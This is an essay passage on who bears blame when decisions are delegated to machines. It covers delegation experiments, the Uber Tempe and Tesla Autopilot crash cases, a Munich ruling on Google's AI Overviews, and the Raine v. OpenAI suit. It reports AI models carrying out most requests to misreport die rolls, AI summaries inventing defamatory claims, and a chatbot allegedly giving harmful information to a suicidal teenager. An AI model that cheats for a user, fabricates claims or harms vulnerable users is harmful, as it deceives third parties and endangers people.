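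The Cs had a good reason to punish A less, since most Bs who received the choice shared equally. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring a player's responsibility by how much that player raised the probability of the unfair split. If *a* is the share of As who are unfair themselves, *d* the share who delegate and *b* the share of Bs who are then unfair, the probability at the start is *p = a + db*. A delegating A raises it from *p* to *b*, and an unfair B raises it from *b* to 1, so A's share of the responsibility is

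*(b − p) / (1 − p)*

With the players' actual choices, *p* was 39% and *b* was 40%, which makes A about 2% responsible. But the Cs gave A a quarter of the punishment they assigned to the two players, apparently because A could have guaranteed a fair result and didn't.

A could shift less blame when no other person could take it. In another version, A could leave the choice to a die with a 40% chance of an unfair result, and the Cs took 2.98 points from A if the result was unfair. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), however, people who delegated a task escaped punishment more easily if they used an algorithm than if they used another person, even though an algorithm might seem more like a die. Participants chose whether a third person's payment would depend on their own results on a logic task or on an agent's. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes about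 as often.

### Telling a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report ten die rolls, paying them one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. A person who always reported sixes would earn 60 cents, against about 35 for honest reports. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

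| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A machine with an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal set on a dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, the rates among those who did were almost the same.

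Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing a rule to report every two as a six forces them to spell out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the method to the machine. Participants may also have taken the dial as permission, since a researcher who offers a profit setting presumably expects some people to use it. The result held when the researchers changed the labels, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Either way, the design of the controls greatly affected how many people cheated.

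People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both, they reported that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. In a similar game about tax, people did ask machines for slightly more cheating, intending them to declare 83% of income compared with 85% for human agents.

The human and AI agents differed much more in how they responded. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions worked better than a general reminder about honesty. All four models are now old, so these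 figures don't show what current models would do. But employees' reluctance to cheat is a safeguard, and a manager loses it by giving the work to a machine that lacks that reluctance.

### What the games show about companies

The experiments are good evidence that delegating can reduce blame and that some people delegate for this reason, but poor evidence of how often companies do so. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed the usual reasons for delegating, such as the other person's knowledge or spare time. The participants had only a few francs or cents at stake, though this was real money, whereas McNamara and colleagues asked developers about imaginary dilemmas.

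Companies may behave better than the participants because they want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But the Cs always knew whether A had delegated, while patients and rejected job applicants often don't know whether a decision about them was delegated. A also had no influence over B's choice, whereas a manager chooses the employee, sets the targets and pays the bonus.

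Because of that influence, it would be a mistake to excuse managers as readily as the Cs excused A. A manager who tells an AI sales agent to maximise renewals and never asks how it does so is in much the same position as a participant who turned the dial to profit. If the agent lies to customers, her vague instruction is a reason to question her rather than to assume she didn't expect the lies.

### Human drivers as crumple zones

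People also judge humans and machines differently when the two share a task. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to take over. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore do too little about faulty automation, and suggested that national safety laws might work better.

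The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many people still blamed the operators.

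In a laboratory experiment reported in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) changed the delegation game so that the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose an unfair outcome directly. So a person may be blamed just for making the final choice, even if none of the options was fair.

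### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. Uber had employed Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

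The board also found serious failings at Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and did too little to check that they stayed alert.

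In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have braked, and watching the road was her job. But Uber chose a system that left her with almost nothing to do for long periods. People are bad at staying alert in such conditions, and the company knew this or should have. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, although Uber had made most of the decisions that left Herzberg's safety depending on one person staying alert.

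### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami divided responsibility differently after another crash involving a distracted driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver must stay attentive. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

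Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. According to Fortune (2025), they also claimed that the system had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn McGee. They said Tesla's advertising had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and made drivers less attentive.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. That is a serious argument about automatic braking, but a weaker one about where drivers could use Autopilot, because a company can restrict a feature to suitable roads even if no competitor does. The tugboat owners lost their case even though few tugs carried radios.

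In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports that it set the damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Because of comparative fault, Tesla owed only its own share of those sums, but it owed all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate:

| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
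|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Although the jury found McGee twice as much at fault as Tesla, more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct. To award these, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law group that supports Tesla, points out that the underlying claims required proof only that the product was defective, not that the company was careless. It argues that a firm that met industry standards and kept improving its warnings does not deserve punishment when someone else was mainly at fault.

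Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, in a decision made public in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla has argued that the Constitution doesn't allow punitive damages to exceed the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

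The Miami verdict alone doesn't show that juries now recognise moral crumple zones. In 2023, Tesla won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*). The Miami and Tempe cases are also hard to compare, because a criminal case requires stronger proof than a claim for damages. Still, Uber had more control over Vasquez's working conditions than Tesla had over McGee, who was a customer in his own car. If Tesla deserves a third of the fault for a crash like McGee's, it is hard to see why Uber would deserve less for Herzberg's death.

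### Leaving the checking to the reader

Google has argued that users of its search engine should check its AI's answers. Two German publishing companies said that in January 2026, searches combining one company's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results. According to the summary, the company was known for dubious practices and lured customers into subscription traps. The publishers said that Google's AI had confused them with unrelated businesses.

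The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, then asked for more information three weeks later. The publishers said a similar overview had appeared in the meantime.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich banned Google from repeating most of the disputed claims in its AI Overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). The court held Google directly liable because it treated the overviews as Google's own content. PPC Land (2026) reports three reasons from the judgment: the overviews used their own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the facts, according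 to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Google's argument is more reasonable when the person who fails to check is the one who gets hurt. Here, readers could check but publishers got hurt, and publishers had no way to make readers check. A reader would also have had to go through every source to find that a claim appeared in none of them, which is the work a summary is supposed to save.

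The ruling is an interim injunction, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intended to appeal. A few days later, a Berlin court took a different view. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The two cases involved different areas of law, so both decisions could stand. Grünecker thinks the most important part of the Munich ruling may be that once somebody reports a false statement, Google may have to check whether the sources support it, though it doesn't have to monitor every overview. That gives the checking to the company that can do it most easily and can also correct the result.

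### What a human reviewer needs

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's output before they act on it, and expect that person to catch its mistakes. Suppose a health insurer has an AI system decide on claims and employs a nurse to approve the decisions. If the insurer sends her 400 claims in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can properly check only 80, or one in five. She can fairly be asked how she chose those 80, but whoever set the quota is responsible for the other 320.

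More time would not help much if she saw only the system's recommendation. She also needs the medical records it relied on and some idea of the mistakes it tends to make. Without training, she might look carefully for spelling errors and miss that the system regularly confuses two drugs. The developer or the insurer has to tell her about such mistakes, because she sees too few cases to spot the patterns herself.

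She also needs authority to reject a recommendation without being penalised for it. An insurer can formally give her this authority and then take it away in practice by marking her down whenever she disagrees with the system.

Blaming her is fair when she has all four of these things and approves an obviously wrong decision because she was watching a film. If any is missing, she is responsible only for what she could still have done, which usually includes telling someone that she can't do the job properly. Vasquez had the authority to brake and, according to the safety board, probably the time. But the car gave her almost no warning, and Uber had done little to keep her alert.

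An organisation can test whether its human oversight works. The insurer could slip 50 claims with known errors into the nurse's ordinary work. If she catches 45 of them when she reviews 80 claims a day but only 10 when she reviews 400, the insurer knows the quota is the problem. If it keeps the quota anyway, it can't reasonably blame her for the next wrong decision.

### Users who know what they are doing

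Companies can fairly reply that some users are at fault and are not crumple zones. McGee pressed the accelerator while he wasn't looking at the road, and needed no special training to know that this was dangerous. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because the most reckless customers misuse it, and that makers who fear huge verdicts may leave out features that save lives. A criminal who spends days tricking a model into writing malicious software should answer for the damage, and so should the participants who turned the dial to profit because they wanted the machine to lie for them.

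This reply is strongest when the user understood the danger, could easily have avoided it and deliberately bypassed a safeguard. It is weaker when the company knew that many ordinary users would make the same mistake. If a system makes driving feel effortless, some drivers will stop paying attention, and its maker can plan for that even though those drivers are also at fault.

The case for blaming the user is weaker still when the user is a child in distress. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him over several months and gave him harmful information. That November, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his misuse of the product. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone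 from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

California law still lets a company blame the user, so other defendants will probably try this defence. But forbidding a use in the terms of use does not settle whether the company should have expected it. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some are teenagers and that some of those teenagers are suicidal. A suicidal person is also less able than most to weigh a warning or follow a rule.

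OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. This is evidence that one of its safeguards was working, but it also suggests that the system had repeatedly detected signs of danger. That raises the question of why OpenAI had not designed it to end such conversations or bring in a person who could help.
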